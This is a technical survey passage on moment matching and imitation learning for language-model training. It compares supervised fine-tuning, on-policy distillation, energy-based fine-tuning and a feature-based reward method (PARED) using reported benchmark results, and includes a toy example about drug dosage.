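| Inverse reinforcement learning with entropy | Linear rewards, known dynamics, large enough N | KL divergence between trajectories, above the best in the class | 1/N |
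| Inverse reinforcement learning with entropy | Linear rewards that include the true one, known dynamics | Imitation gap | 1/√N, plus entropy bias |
| Matching with penalties on reward and policy | Unknown dynamics, K practice episodes, rich enough value functions | Saddle-point gap with fixed penalties included | 1/K + 1/N |

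## Moment matching for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing is a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The model is the policy, and a reference response, written by a person or a stronger model, is a demonstration.

The usual way to train a model on reference responses is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

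−Σ_t log π( y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1} )

where x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the response. This is behavioural cloning with log loss.

One can also treat the whole response as a single action, so that T = 1. Reward moments, off-policy Q moments and on-policy Q moments are then the same, because the learner and expert get the same prompts and the action value of a response is its reward. The designer only has to choose which functions of the response to compare.

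### What gets easier and what stays hard

Training a language model on single responses requires no separate simulator, because each step just appends a token to the text. Resets are also easy, since the model can continue from any point in a reference text, whereas FILTER needs a simulator that can place a robot in a demonstrated state. These advantages do not extend to conversations, where the user's next message is a random transition whose probabilities the designer does not know.

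Search can still require a great many samples. Each token leads to a state that no other path reaches, so text has the same structure as the tree that made exploration so difficult earlier. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems that require n intermediate results, where the model reaches each result with probability p once it has reached that result's prerequisites. If only the final answer earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is of order p^{n/2}, or about 0.001 for p = 0.5 and n = 20.

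Their remedy rewards the model each time it reaches a new intermediate result from a reference solution. It does not match how often the solution's author visits each state. Reaching the final answer earns full credit for any skipped results, so the model can find a better route than the reference without losing reward.

The designer must also still choose a function class that contains the true reward but does not penalise harmless differences. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on competition mathematics problems: the large model DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs. Their response-length distributions differed by 30% in total variation distance and their frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

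### Realizability and horizon

Foster and colleagues' result suggests that cloning should work well for text, since tokens are discrete and one network chooses them all. Yet practitioners often get better results from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses, a teacher model assigns probabilities to their tokens, and the student reduces its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. The classical explanation is that training on its own text stops the student's errors from compounding over a long response. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise that the student cannot represent the teacher's policy (non-realizability).

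Tests of the realizable case used teachers of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. Each student started from the same base model as its teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning fell well short of the expert when the demonstrations came from other sources, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

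These experiments show no sign of compounding errors when the student can represent the teacher. But they do not fully isolate the effect of realizability, because a teacher initialized from the student's weights also generates text to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, so training has to change the student less.

The paper's theory sets T = 1, so an error has no later steps to affect. Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one. The expert almost always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce, but once in 1,000 times it gives the other correct answer, which the student can produce. After 1,000 demonstrations for this question, there is a 37% chance that the student has never seen the answer it needs and must guess between that answer and the wrong one. A student that can ask for the expert's probabilities can immediately tell which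 is correct, because the expert gives the wrong answer a probability of zero.

In general, any method that uses only demonstrations has a worst-case loss at least of order C log|Π|/N, capped at the largest possible loss. C is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best student policy and the expert give to the same response. It is 1,000 in the example and 1 if the student can represent an optimal expert.

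So interaction can help without any compounding. How much compounding adds when a small student writes long responses remains open.

Interaction also helps only if the expert's probabilities guide the particular student being trained towards reward. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, which initially solved 25.0% of a set of competition problems. The student reached 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as its teacher, but only 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

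### Distillation with action-value moments

*Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (Jia, 2024) applies the 2021 framework to distillation. It matches action values, as OVI does, instead of token probabilities. The teacher is an unusually convenient interactive expert because it gives its probabilities for every possible next token after any text, so the learner can compute the expert's average of f exactly.

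The objective is the sum of an off-policy payoff, computed on text the teacher wrote, and an on-policy payoff, computed on text the student wrote. Each payoff has its own value network. The student starts from supervised fine-tuning. Each training round takes several gradient steps on the value networks to increase the payoffs, then one step on the student to decrease their sum.

Jia proves that if action values lie between −1 and 1, both payoffs are at most a constant times the total variation distance between the teacher's and student's token probabilities. (This range is natural if the only reward is one score for the whole response.) Minimising total variation therefore minimises only an upper bound on the moment error. But if the value networks could represent every function in that range, the moment error would equal the total variation distance up to scale. Any advantage of moment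 matching over minimising total variation must come from functions the networks cannot represent or from differences in training.

The main experiment distilled OpenLLaMA-7B into a 3-billion-parameter student that follows instructions. The table gives GPT-4's ratings on the first three test sets and the overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) on the last two. MiniLLM and DistiLLM are earlier distillation methods based on Kullback–Leibler divergences.

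| Model or method | DollyEval | SelfInst | VicunaEval | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.8 | 56.7 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.8 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's text | 50.2 | 46.8 | 38.8 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| MiniLLM | 58.7 | 51.8 | 44.2 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| DistiLLM | 59.2 | 53.4 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| Moment matching | 59.8 | 54.2 | 47.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 |

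Moment matching beat every other distillation method on all five test sets. It also beat them with T5 students of three sizes on summarisation, translation and reasoning. However, MiniLLM and DistiLLM already achieved most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The margin over DistiLLM was 0.6 to 1.5 points, and on the first two test sets it was no larger than the reported variation over three runs.

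The student also outscored its teacher on four of the five test sets. A perfect imitator would only equal the teacher, so these scores measure something besides imitation.

In a more direct comparison, Jia changed the distance and kept the rest of the set-up similar. Moment matching outperformed total variation and three divergences on teacher text, on student text and on both together, and using both worked best. It needs extra memory for the value networks and extra computation to train them.

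### Energy-based fine-tuning

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced, needs no teacher probabilities and no discriminator. It takes the beginning of a text as a context c and compares the average features of the model's completions with those of reference completions:

L = E_c ‖ E_{ŷ∼π}[ φ(c, ŷ) ] − E_y[ φ(c, y) ] ‖²

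This loss is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations, squared and computed separately for each context. Most contexts have only one reference completion, so EBFT uses that completion's features in place of the unknown average over reference completions. This adds the variance of the reference features to the loss, but the variance does not depend on the model, so the expected gradient is unchanged.

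The feature extractor is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. EBFT runs it on the context and completion and records the last token's activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. It scales each of these three vectors to unit length and joins them. It then whitens the result, rescaling it so that a few strongly correlated directions do not dominate the distance.

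For each context, the model writes n completions (four in the experiments). Leaving out some scaling details, completion j earns the reward

r_j = 2 φ(ŷ_j) · φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} φ(ŷ_j) · φ(ŷ_i)

where φ(ŷ_j) is short for φ(c, ŷ_j). The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other completions. GMMIL's witness has the same two parts. A policy-gradient step then makes completions with above-average rewards more likely. When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed the penalty and trained on features alone, the model's log loss on held-out text rose during training.

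Because a language model can restart from any point in a text, collecting completions takes little compute. For a 12-token text and 4-token completions, EBFT uses the first four tokens as one context and the first eight as another. It generates both completions in parallel, adding one token to each per pass through the network. A mask ensures that each new token attends only to its own context and the earlier tokens of its own completion. In the coding experiments, a 1,024-token text with 8-token completions provides 127 contexts.

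All these contexts are expert states, and the model can stray from them for only eight tokens. As with FILTER, which also starts from expert states, a small error over this short span may not mean a small error over a full response. In practice, though, EBFT's feature loss also stayed below that of the other methods on much longer completions.

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which here rewards a program for passing all its tests. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 100,000 programming questions. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks.

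| Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the most likely answer | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Solved within 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Log loss on held-out text | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |

EBFT also worked on raw code without tests, where RLVR is impossible, solving 54.8% of problems compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning. On translation with Llama-3.2-1B, EBFT scored 0.725 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 0.717 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.697 for RLVR. Starting from a fine-tuned model raised RLVR's score to 0.724 and EBFT's to 0.734.

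EBFT reached a lower log loss than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss directly. EBFT usually includes a small log-loss term, but it beat supervised fine-tuning on the programming questions even without one. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to whitening, which makes the feature loss approximate the log loss of a whole completion when the model is already close to the data.

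The comparison favours EBFT in some ways. The reported results are the best of nine configurations for EBFT, four for supervised fine-tuning and two for RLVR. RLVR ran without a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain part of its high log loss. One pass through the programming data took about 36 hours with EBFT, compared with half an hour with supervised fine-tuning.

Features from a network with random weights performed only modestly worse than those from the trained copy, so the improvement does not depend heavily on features that capture meaning. A larger feature network did not help.

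Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their features are nearly rich enough that two distributions with the same feature averages must be the same. This can't hold for arbitrary distributions, because many different distributions share the same averages. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ possible eight-token completions, while the features give only a few thousand averages per context. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) matches whole distributions of token features, but its results also do not establish that matching these determines the distribution of complete texts.

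### PARED: a reward from eight named features

A designer can also choose a few features that people understand. PARED, which Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, propose, describes each response with eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from the model Gemma 3 27B
- the proportions of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds from word frequencies
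- the length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration, and the model's reward is log D. The discriminator can do no better than chance if and only if each of the 44 terms has the same average over the model's responses as over the demonstrations. PARED keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's recent responses during training.

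Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from other language models. GPT-5.1 answered the HH-RLHF prompts separately for adults and for children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the UltraFeedback prompts. The table covers runs with 4,000 demonstrations. The AUC is the probability that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random response from the model, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the share of decided comparisons in which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

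| Model and prompts | Start | Squared MMD | AUC | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.065 → 0.020 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | Fine-tuned | 0.008 → 0.024 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | Original | 0.028 → 0.006 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | Fine-tuned | 0.007 → 0.011 | 0.61 → 0.58 | 66.6% |
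| Gemma 3 4B, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.154 → 0.138 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HH-RLHF | Fine-tuned | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 61.8% |

Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED moved the features much closer to those of the demonstrations, and the judge preferred the result. Gemma's features barely moved, and the result improved very little according to the judge.

The runs that started from fine-tuned models are harder to explain. Supervised fine-tuning alone had scored 79.0%, 56.1% and 50.1% in the three settings, so PARED improved on it every time, yet the MMD increased every time. The improvement therefore did not come from a closer overall match on these features. (The researchers reset the kernel's bandwidth at each measurement, so small changes in MMD mean little, but on HH-RLHF Qwen's tripled.)

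A simpler reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, did better than PARED on Gemma from both starting points, with 68.4% and 75.9%. On Qwen it tied with PARED from the original model and did worse from the fine-tuned one. Each setting had one training run, so it is hard to tell how much of this unevenness is due to chance.

The discriminator may also learn which model wrote a response instead of what makes it good. In a separate test, it distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's responses with an AUC of 0.87. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one without, the AUC was only 0.68.

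Named features make some failures easy to diagnose. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the discriminator, its weights favoured long responses. The fine-tuned Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.08, meaning the discriminator scored the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's. With refitting, responses stayed near 650 tokens.

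### Matching the features and getting the dose wrong

Suppose a patient should take 10 mg of a drug per day, and pharmacists explain this in two equally common ways. A designer trains a model to match the pharmacists on two features: whether the response says "10 mg" and whether it says "twice a day".

| Response | Daily dose | Pharmacists | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg twice a day | 10 mg | 50% | 0% |
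| 10 mg once a day | 10 mg | 50% | 0% |
| 5 mg once a day | 5 mg | 0% | 50% |
| 10 mg twice a day | 20 mg | 0% | 50% |

Both features average 0.5 for the pharmacists and for the model, so the feature-matching loss is zero. But if a correct daily dose earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the pharmacists always earn 1 and the model always earns 0. Every linear function of the two features, even with a constant added, differs from this reward by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four responses. With e = 0.5 and T = 1, the earlier bound for a reward outside the class allows a gap of 2eT = 1, which equals the gap between the pharmacists and the model.

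The product of the two features averages 0 for the pharmacists and 0.5 for the model, so adding it as a feature would reveal the error. PARED's discriminator includes products of features, but none of its eight features records the dose. The four responses have about the same length and topic, so PARED could detect the error only if the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness happened to score correct and incorrect doses differently.

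Log loss detects this mismatch without a list of features. The pharmacists always write "twice" after "5 mg", so a model that never does so has infinite log loss on their text. This is a good reason to keep a log-loss term alongside feature matching, as EBFT's usual objective does.
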